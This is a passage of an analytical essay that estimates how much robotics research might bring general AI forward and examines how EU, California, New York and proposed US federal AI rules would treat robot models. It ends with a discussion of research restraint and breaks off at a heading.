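Most of these data are old. Cockburn and colleagues' counts stop around 2015, and the three patent studies stop in 2018 or 2019. All four predate VLAs such as RT-2, so they can't show whether these models have made spillover easier.

Patents are also a poor measure of how AI methods spread. AI laboratories often publish a method without patenting it, or keep it secret. PPO, for example, reached other developers through a published paper. A company that found robot data useful for training its chatbot might tell nobody. Robotics companies have more reason to patent, since competitors can buy a machine and take it apart. This may be why robotics had 41% of the patents in Cockburn and colleagues' data but only 22% of the papers.

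Counting also gives the same weight to a minor improvement as to a breakthrough. Li and colleagues model the number of citations a paper receives, *y*, from its rank in the field, *x*:

y = Cx^(−α)

*C* is the top paper's citation count, and a larger α means that a few papers receive more of the total. If α were 1 and the top paper had 10,000 citations, the hundredth-ranked paper would have 100. When influence is this uneven, robotics could matter a great deal because of one idea, even if very few of its ideas spread. It could also receive thousands of routine citations without bringing general AI any closer.

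A more informative study would trace the origins of the methods in a few dozen leading language models, not only DeepSeek's. It would follow the citations in their technical reports back several steps, and record where researchers first tested each method and whether another field had an alternative at the time.

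## How much sooner could robotics research bring general AI?

Counting papers and patents can show how closely two fields are linked, but not how much sooner one advances because of the other. Nobody has measured this for robotics and general AI, so the best available approach is to split the question into parts, estimate each one and see which estimates most affect the answer. With plausible estimates, a useful advance in robotics brings general AI forward by days rather than months. The effect could be much larger if robotics supplied an ability that general AI requires.

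### The parts of the estimate

Suppose roboticists find a training method that gets the same result with less computing power. How much sooner general AI arrives then depends on:

- *g*, the size of the gain (if *g* is 2, the method needs half the computing power)
- *p*, the chance that the method also works outside robotics
- *q*, the chance that general AI would arrive before anyone else found the method
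- *d*, the delay caused by taking people and computers away from other AI research

They combine like this:

time saved = p × q × (ln g / ln r) − d

Here *r* is the factor by which algorithms improve in a year anyway. The formula uses logarithms because improvements multiply. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, for example, they improve 36-fold in two years.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They related a model's score *C* to the computing power *F* used to train it:

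C = k ln F + b

In this equation, *k* is how much extra computing power raises the score, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Across three families of models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50.

The values of *g*, *p* and *q* in this example are illustrative. A 1.5-fold gain would save ln 1.5 / ln 6 = 0.23 years, or about 2.7 months. If the method has a 10% chance of carrying over, the expected saving falls to about eight days.

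Even that saving lasts only until someone else would have found the method. Suppose roboticists publish it this January, and language-model developers would otherwise have found it next January. For a year, language models are up to 2.7 months ahead of where they would have been. After that, the lead is gone, so if general AI arrives in five years, the robotics work will have hardly changed the date. With a 25% chance that general AI comes first, the expected saving is about two days.

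The formula leaves out the extra progress that would remain after others caught up. If the better models made AI research 5% faster during that year, this progress would amount to about 18 days. With a 10% chance of carrying over, it would add roughly two days on average.

The lag between Chinese and American laboratories is a rough guide to how long others might take to make the same discovery. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. The longer figure is closer to the time needed for independent discovery, but it describes whole models rather than individual discoveries, and a shortage of chips also holds Chinese developers back.

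A single idea can take much longer to find. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. It also suggests that AI could produce a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, AI could find in months a method that people might have overlooked for five years, which would reduce the value of finding it first in robotics.

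### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their values in the example. It ignores *d*.

| Input | Example (2 days) | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | 1.5 times | 1.1 times: 0.5 days | 10 times: 12 days |
| Chance of carrying over | 10% | 1%: 0.2 days | 50%: 10 days |
| Chance that general AI comes before others find the method | 25% | 5%: 0.4 days | 100%: 8 days |
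| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 6 times | 50 times: 0.9 days | 2 times: 5 days |

The estimate depends most on the chance that a robotics method carries over to other fields, because that chance has the widest range of plausible values. PPO shows that a method tested on simulated robots can carry over, but nobody knows how many similar methods did not. The time saved grows more slowly than the size of the gain. A tenfold gain would save less than six times as much time as a 1.5-fold gain, because the rest of the field would make up the difference at an accelerating rate.

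Combining all the less favourable values gives a saving of about six minutes. Combining all the more favourable ones gives about 20 months, provided general AI is far enough away to allow it. The formula alone therefore cannot settle the question, but it shows what someone has to believe to expect a large effect.

The example also treats algorithms as the only source of progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues while algorithms improve sixfold a year, effective computing power grows 30-fold a year. The 1.5-fold gain then equals ln 1.5 / ln 30 years of progress, or about 1.4 months instead of 2.7.

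### How large could a gain be?

The benefit of many AI improvements depends on the scale of training, so a method's results on robots can be a poor guide to its value elsewhere. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a network design that is 1.1 times as efficient in small training runs and four times as efficient in runs 100,000 times larger. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the first gain is worth 19 days of progress and the second about nine months. Robot models are mostly small, so a roboticist could discover something valuable and see only a slight improvement. A method could also help robot models but not large ones, if it fixes a weakness that large models do not have.

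The gain might also come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. This makes data a promising source of large gains, but the gains in the study came from better collections of web text and were measured mostly with multiple-choice questions. Robot recordings would have to improve the same kinds of ability to have a comparable effect.

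Reasoning models are a useful comparison because they brought a very large gain. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers grew rapidly and sped up progress, but that if this acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward once, by less than a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration from reasoning models on one of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

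A robotics discovery as important as reasoning models might therefore bring general AI most of a year sooner if nobody else were close to the same discovery. Even if it saved a full year, the example's 10% chance of carrying over and 25% chance that general AI comes first would reduce the expected saving to about nine days.

### What robotics takes away

People who work on robots cannot spend the same hours on language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of software progress that makes it possible to put a rough number on this:

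speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If an AI company moves 5% of its researchers to robotics, its other work slows to 0.95^0.55, or about 97%, of its former speed. The company loses about ten days of progress a year. If it also moves 5% of its research computing power, it loses about 18 days. Both figures exceed the eight days in the worked example, even before accounting for what others would have discovered.

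However, most roboticists would not otherwise be improving language models. Some would build other machines, and many investors in robotics would not fund language models instead. If only a tenth of the people in the example would have worked on language models, diverting them to robotics delays progress by about one day a year. Robotics could easily delay general AI slightly on balance, particularly if a leading AI company moves some of its best researchers to robotics.

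### Continual learning

Continual learning could be worth more than the formula suggests. An AI that cannot learn on the job may be unable to replace a human worker however cheaply its developers can train it. If continual learning were the last missing piece, solving it sooner would bring general AI forward by the whole time that others still needed:

time saved = chance that robotics solves it first in a general form × chance that it is the last missing piece × time others would still have needed

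With illustrative values of 5%, 20% and two years, this gives about a week. With 20%, 50% and three years, it gives more than three months. This is the strongest argument for the student's worry, and it depends on robotics producing a solution that works for other kinds of AI.

The simplest method of continual learning is *replay*, in which a developer mixes some data from old tasks into the training for each new one. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, from the University of Texas at Austin, KAIST and Microsoft, shows how much difference replay can make. Without it, the robot model π0's success rate on each earlier object-handling task fell by an average of 70 percentage points as it learned later ones. A method that discourages changes to important weights only reduced the fall to 61 points. When the researchers replayed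 a fifth of the old data, the success rate did not fall.

Pretrained models also needed less old data. With 2% of the old data, their success on earlier tasks fell by roughly 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 points for small models trained from scratch.

π0 retained much of what it seemed to forget. After it had learned a new task, the researchers took its vision-language part and retrained it on the old task. It regained its best performance there in 6% to 11% of the original training time. In contrast, a small model trained from scratch took longer to relearn a task than to learn it the first time on three of the four sets of tasks.

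These results are encouraging for robots, but they show little that would be new to the rest of AI. Replay is an old method, and much of the resistance to forgetting came from vision-language pretraining. The paper cites language-model studies from 2022 which found that pretraining reduces forgetting without eliminating it. Learning ten simulated tasks, with clear boundaries between them and old data still available, is also much easier than learning from months of ordinary work.

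Developers of software agents have strong reasons to work out for themselves how a model can keep learning from experience. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* explains that current agents make up for lacking this ability with large collections of text files, from which software selects notes for the model to read. The goal described in the essay is an AI office worker that updates its weights every night and can use what it learned from a mistake 200 days earlier.

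Robotics companies may still have an advantage in continual learning, because they have more reason to look for ways to change a model's weights safely. A software agent can write down a customer's preferences and read them later, but a robot cannot easily write down how a stiff drawer feels, and notes are a poor substitute for learning a movement. A reliable method could be useful in any network. However, there seems to be no documented case so far of a language-model developer adopting a continual-learning method that began in robotics.

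### World models

A world model predicts what happens next in a scene. With *s* for the scene, *a* for an action and *t* for the time, it learns:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A world model predicts the probability of each possible next scene, given the present scene and an action. Suppose a robot needs the bottom bowl in a stack. Planning software gives the model two possible actions, pulling the bowl out or lifting the others off first. The model predicts a falling stack for the first and a free bowl for the second, so the software chooses the second. Training the model requires no human labels, because the next frame of a recording supplies the right answer.

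Several companies develop world models for robots. Nvidia offers a family of them called Cosmos for robots and self-driving cars. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could plan the movements of a robot arm. The robot recordings made up less than 0.01% of the total, but they supplied the link between actions and results that ordinary video lacks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's robotics team grew out of research on world simulation, so there too the world models came first.

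Researchers also develop world models without robots. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a version of the video game *Doom* inside their system's learned model of the game. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene a person can explore.

Researchers have also applied the idea to programming. In 2025 Meta released Code World Model, a language model trained partly on records of how a program's variables change as each line runs. Each line of code is treated as an action, and the state of the computer takes the place of the scene. This is good evidence that learning to predict the results of actions can be applied far from robotics, but the data came from running programs, which is cheaper than running robots.

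Robotics research on world models therefore seems less likely than its work on continual learning to bring general AI much sooner. If a roboticist found a much better way to train world models, it could help with video, games and perhaps planning in general. But so many other groups are working on the same problem that one of them would probably find the improvement before general AI arrived anyway. Better predictions of how a bowl falls may also do little to help a model write code, though a better training method might.

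### Robots that build data centres

Robots could also bring general AI sooner by building data centres or chip factories, even if robotics research taught other AI researchers nothing. OpenAI wants its first robots to help with infrastructure. In this case, hardware improvements such as better gearboxes could also speed up AI, because a stronger or cheaper robot could matter as much as a more intelligent one.

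Extra computing power lets developers train larger models and researchers run more experiments. In Tadepalli's model, 10% more research computing power makes software progress about 4% faster, which adds about 16 days of progress for every year that the extra computing power lasts.

As a large example, suppose robots allowed every AI data centre to open three months early. If computing power for training grows fivefold a year, developers would have 5^0.25, or about 1.5 times, as much of it at any given date as they would without the robots. This matches the algorithmic gain in the first example, so it would also bring general AI forward by about 1.4 months if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year. Unlike a new method, the extra capacity would keep its value when another laboratory had the same idea.

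Robots are a long way from saving three months everywhere. Rivière and Denain found in their review that robots could still connect cables inside a computer only in the laboratory and with severe limits. Construction also depends on things such as permits, power connections and chip deliveries, which robots on the site cannot speed up. Chip factories already move silicon wafers automatically, so general-purpose robots would help less there.

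Timing also limits this effect. If general AI arrives before robots can do much building, their building work cannot have made it arrive sooner. Robots could still greatly increase the amount of AI that people can run afterwards.

### How fast AI is advancing without robots

AI's recent pace makes these savings look small. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that this measure fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

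The acceleration may not last, and none of the following explanations for it involves robotics. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that two years of ordinary research may simply have produced results at the same time, followed by larger training runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

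Pretraining loss would not reflect some contributions from robotics, though. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure does not depend on later reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. PPO's descendants are used at this later stage, so a new method like PPO could matter a great deal without changing the loss curve.

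Broader measures also show faster progress. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

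Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research. Tadepalli puts that share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments.

Algorithms seem to be a large part of this progress. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. This makes a new algorithm more valuable in one sense, but it also means that a robotics laboratory has to compete with companies that are finding new algorithms very quickly.

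If overall AI progress doubles in speed, the time saved by any one-off gain halves. The 2.7 months in the worked example become about 1.4, and the two days become one. General AI that was three years away at the old pace would be 18 months away, even without any contribution from robotics. The faster pace would probably also shorten the time others need to find a robotics method themselves.

### Do forecasters include robotics?

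No published forecast of when general AI will arrive seems to treat robotics research as a separate cause. Ho and colleagues, for instance, extend the trend in benchmark scores to predict that by October 2028 leading models will complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their calculation does not depend on how robotics develops.

Forecasts that extend past trends already include robotics' usual contribution, because those trends reflect everything that contributed to them, including PPO. Adding a separate allowance for robotics would count that contribution twice. A forecaster should move the date only if robotics is likely to contribute more or less than it did in the past. The billions of dollars now going into robot companies are one reason to expect more, but AI companies are making their own discoveries so quickly that robotics' share could fall.

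The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) considers how frontier models could speed up robotics, rather than how robotics could speed up AI. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), robots spread through the economy after AI has overtaken people at research, so they are a consequence of general AI rather than a cause. Under one long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system counts as general AI only if it can, among other things, assemble a detailed model car with robotic hardware. Progress in robotics would therefore bring forward the date when a system meets this definition, even if it never improved a language model.

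## Which AI rules would cover a general model built for robots?

The main laws on general-purpose AI apply to models that are large or capable enough, whatever research went into them. They would cover a chatbot whose developers borrowed a training method from robotics, but usually not the robot project that produced the method. The European Union (EU) and California already have such laws in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the US Congress is considering several bills.

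### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition does not mention text or rule out models that control robots.

Nobody can easily measure how wide a range of tasks is, so the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, has published a simpler test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set two conditions. Training must have used more than 10²³ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication), and the model must be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. For many large language models, developers can estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

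C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³.

The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because the Commission considers that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. This is nearly the opposite of Brooks's view that language is simple once a system can sense and move. Because of the Commission's choice, a robotics model that outputs only movements fails the test, however much computing power went into it.

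The test is only a guide, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech could meet both conditions and still not be general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if it is general and competent. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

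A world model that turns a written description into video produces an output on the Commission's list, even if its developers built it to train robots. If training it took more than 10²³ operations, it would probably count as general-purpose, but a robot policy trained inside it might not.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking. The Commission can place a model below the 10²⁵ threshold in the same category if its capabilities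 or impact justify it.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### Modified models and research before release

Many robot models are made by modifying another developer's vision-language model, so it matters who is responsible for the modified version. As a guide, the Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. The company's duties then cover only the modification. For example, it would have to summarise the robot data it added, but not the web data that the first developer used.

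The Commission treats all of a developer's further work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, which starts with the main pretraining run. On that reading, Gemini Robotics could count as a later stage of Gemini, because Google DeepMind made both. But a startup that did the same work on another company's model would usually have no duties as a provider.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much robot training changes a model. Training on robot data alone can almost wipe out a VLM's ability to answer questions about images, as in the *TwinBrainVLA* experiment, and this can take far less than a third of the original computing power. The Commission says the main test is whether a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly, so it could disregard the one-third figure in an extreme case. But in the extreme cases seen so far, models have lost abilities,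 which gives a regulator little reason to worry.

If forgetting leaves a VLA able only to move an arm, the model may no longer count as general-purpose and could fall outside the law. Co-training that preserves a model's language skills makes it more likely to qualify.

The Act also broadly exempts research. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development on any model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. So a university group that trains a robot policy, tests it in the laboratory and publishes the method has no duties under the Act.

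The pre-release exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This affects robotics more than most AI research, because a company may want to put prototypes in people's homes to collect data. Losing the exclusion does not make the robot's model general-purpose. The company would have to follow any rules that apply to the test, but would still have no duty to consider where its findings might be used.

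Developers of the largest models have duties before release, despite the exemption. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. They can know this before training starts because they have to reserve the computers in advance. The Commission also expects developers to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life.

### California and New York

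California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers *frontier models*. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these as models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The 10²⁶ threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousand times its threshold for a general-purpose model.

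The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, and that could matter if a small company adapted an open model that had already passed 10²⁶. The adapted model would exceed the threshold from the start, but it is less clear that the company would count as having trained it.

California's law requires the most advanced AI developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers. Some of the developers' duties apply before release, since the framework must cover how a company secures the weights of unreleased models and how it uses frontier models internally (Latham & Watkins,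 *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and agreed changes with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law. Both states place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

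Neither law is likely to apply to a robot model soon. A VLA with 5 billion parameters would have to train on more than 3,000 trillion tokens to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Many general AI models also fall below that threshold. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

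### The bills in Congress

No federal law yet covers frontier models in this way. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, has gone furthest. As introduced, it would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that companies which only use other developers' AI tools would have the lightest duties. A robotics company that builds on someone else's VLM might well be in that group.

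The discussion draft behind the bill also counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold would have exempted many robotics startups, whatever they trained.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. An earlier version of the House package would have suspended, for three years, state laws on how companies build models.

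The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the student's worry because it is the only one of these proposals that would let the government control the pace of progress as well as the safety of a given model. Evaluators inside an AI company might also notice when its researchers adopted a method from robotics, but they would not see where the method began.

### Three invented models

The following models are invented, and all of them are on sale in both the EU and the United States, including New York.

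The *movement model* takes in camera images and commands and outputs only robot movements. Its developer trained it from scratch on robot recordings and simulations, using 10²⁴ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, but the model cannot generate language, images or video. The Commission considers two similar examples out of scope, a model for chess or video games and a model of weather or physical systems, each trained with 10²⁴ operations.

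A lawyer could argue that the movement model is general-purpose anyway. If it could cook, mend clothes, assemble furniture and care for a garden, and worked in many kinds of robot, it would seem to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Both the Act's wording and the Commission's exceptions leave room for this argument. It would be weak for today's robots, which still struggle to transfer their skills to new tasks and places, but it will get stronger as they improve.

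The *adapted VLA* starts from an open VLM with 4 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, training the VLM took 6 × 4 billion × 10 trillion = 2.4 × 10²³ operations, so it is probably a general-purpose model. A startup then trains it on 200 billion tokens of robot data, which takes 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of what the VLM's original training took. The startup would have to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens to become the provider of a general-purpose model under the one-third rule.

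The VLM's developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but it does not have to supply the technical documentation because it released the model under a free and open-source licence. In the unusual case that the developer had clearly excluded the EU market, the startup would count as the VLM's provider once it sold the robot there.

The *frontier model* is a general model that writes text and code. Its developer, which has annual revenue of $5 billion, used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and included robot recordings in the pretraining data. The model is above every threshold with or without the recordings. Leaving them out would make the developer's summary of training data slightly shorter but would not otherwise change its duties.

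| Rule | Movement model | Adapted VLA | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Probably none | None for the startup; the VLM's developer owes the last two | All |
| EU: notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | None | None | All |
| California's SB 53, in force | None | None | Safety framework, transparency reports, risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days |
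| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | None | None | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Federal bills, not yet law | Probably none | Probably none, or light duties | Main target |

The movement model and the adapted VLA still have to meet safety rules once they are inside a robot, and in the EU these come mainly from the Machinery Regulation. An amendment in July 2026 moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the machinery rules, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. Machinery law is meant to prevent accidents like the article's example, in which a forklift truck's automatic brake fails to recognise a person. It would not apply to a language-model developer who copied the method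 used to train the brake.

### How a method can cross without any duty

Suppose the startup behind the adapted VLA publishes a reliable method of continual learning that it has discovered. The startup has no duties under any of the AI laws above, because its model is too small and it is not the provider of the VLM. A general AI company reads the paper and spends a month trying the method on small language models. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to this work because it is research before release. The company then plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations that uses the method. It has to notify the Commission only at this point, and it has to report the amount of computing power but not the origin of the method.

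The guidelines explicitly let developers leave out of a model's training total any computing power that improved the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that led to a more efficient way to train. Developers can also leave out the training of value functions, which PPO uses to estimate how well a policy should do, and of reward models. The Commission wants to measure what went into one model, and a total that included every experiment behind it would be almost impossible to calculate.

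Datasets can move from robotics to general AI in a similar way. If a general AI company uses a model to generate private training data, it must count the computing power used, including for examples it discarded. If a robotics laboratory generates the same data and puts it online, the company can train on it without counting that computing power. The legal treatment differs because the second dataset is public, although the data would have the same effect on the model.

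The developer of a general-purpose model has to summarise its training data, so a careful reader could learn that a chatbot had trained on robot recordings. In practice, the summaries are incomplete. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies that had not published detailed ones. Methods are harder to trace than data. A developer has to describe its training process in the technical documentation, but that goes to regulators on request and need not explain who invented each technique.

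A borrowed method could also reduce a developer's legal duties. Suppose a company needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model to a certain level of ability, and a method from robotics makes training 1.5 times as efficient. The company now needs only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, so an equally capable model no longer counts as a frontier model in California or New York. The EU is better prepared for this because its threshold for systemic risk is lower, and the Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve or designate a model based on its capabilities.

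### Should the rules reach the research itself?

There is a good case for leaving this part of the law as it is. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether the crucial method came from robotics, linguistics or elsewhere, and evaluators can detect the danger without knowing the model's history. *Recital 97* in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act accordingly bases the definition of a general-purpose model on how the model functions.

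Regulators would also struggle to identify which robotics research will speed up AI in other fields. An official reviewing the TRPO algorithm in 2015 would have seen a simulated robot learning to hop. TRPO's successor, PPO, helped to train the language model InstructGPT seven years later. An official strict enough to stop TRPO would probably have stopped hundreds of harmless projects too, including work on safer robots. Research also crosses borders more easily than products do. The EU can regulate a foreign company that sells a model in Europe, but it can't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing a paper that Europeans read.

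This approach deals with the safety of each model but hardly at all with timing. By the time a general model reaches a threshold, the method is public and other companies can use it, so blocking one model does not keep the method out of the next. Laws now in force therefore do little for someone who, like the student, wants general AI to arrive later. A limit on how fast capabilities grow, as in the SAFE AI Act, would address timing directly. It could apply to the companies that train general models and would not require any control over robotics.

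Most robotics research probably has very little effect on when general AI arrives, so restricting it would sacrifice a great deal for a small and uncertain delay. A less burdensome rule would require developers of the largest models to tell regulators which outside methods and datasets contributed most to a new model's abilities. Developers would not always know, and they would want to keep some of the answers from competitors. But regulators would learn how often robotics contributes anything important, which nobody can currently work out from patents, citations or published experiments. If it often does, regulators would have a reason to look at robot projects earlier.

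## What should developers weigh before doing or publishing robotics work?

Few laws restrict robotics research, so developers have to decide for themselves which projects to do and what to publish. Two ideas from research on technological risk, *capabilities externalities* and *differential technology development*, can help, although neither was originally about robotics.

### What the two ideas mean for robotics

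In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) introduced the term "capabilities externalities" for improvements in a model's general abilities that are a side effect of safety research. For example, a researcher might want a model to notice when an image is unlike anything in its training data. One method might improve only this skill, while another might do so by making the model better at recognising images in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider such general improvements bad in themselves, but a more capable model can be safer or more dangerous, so it is hard to know whether the research has reduced the overall risk. They recommend measuring a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety.

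Most roboticists are not doing safety research, and many improve general abilities on purpose. A questionnaire in the same paper asks whether a project advances state estimation (working out the current situation from observations), planning or sequential decision making, among other things. Much robot-learning research does, so it would count as ordinary capabilities research under the questionnaire. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that capabilities researchers focus on AI's potential benefits while safety researchers focus on the worst risks. They do not ask capabilities researchers to stop.

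The measurement is still useful with robot performance in place of safety. Suppose one method raises a robot's success at chores by 20 percentage points and has no effect on a language model's programming score. Another raises success at chores by 22 points and the programming score by 5. Someone who wants better robots without speeding up general AI should choose the first method, even though the second makes a slightly better robot.

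Differential technology development is the idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an early version in 2002, arguing that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest in *Differential technology development* that governments, philanthropic funders and companies could use the idea when deciding what to support. Their main precedent is the effort to advance low-emission technologies ahead of the more harmful ones they can replace.

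The idea applies to robotics when developers can realistically choose which technology to develop first or replace one with another. For example, a soft gripper that can hold any fruit without bruising it might make a harvesting robot practical without a new learning algorithm. Order matters more for continual learning. A model that keeps learning after its developer has tested it may stop behaving as it did in the tests, so developers should ideally have a reliable way to detect such changes first. But they can't choose a better order without some sense of what each technology will lead to, and the effects of general methods are especially hard to foresee.

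### The case for restraint

If general AI could kill everyone, even a little more time to prepare could be valuable. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each extra month of preparation reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Bringing general AI forward by two days, as in the earlier worked example, would then cause about 53,000 deaths on average, out of a world population of 8 billion. Counting future generations as well would make the loss far larger.

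Even if each of a thousand laboratories is right that its own paper hardly matters, the papers could together make a noticeable difference. Waiting leaves a laboratory free to publish later, whereas it cannot take a method back once it has published it.

Restraint need not mean giving up robotics, either. A researcher who moves from learning algorithms to gripper design can still build useful machines.

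This argument depends on what people do with the extra time. The time could be very valuable if safety researchers use it to solve problems they would otherwise have left unsolved. If companies mostly use it to build more data centres, general AI might arrive slightly later but no more safely.

### The case against restraint

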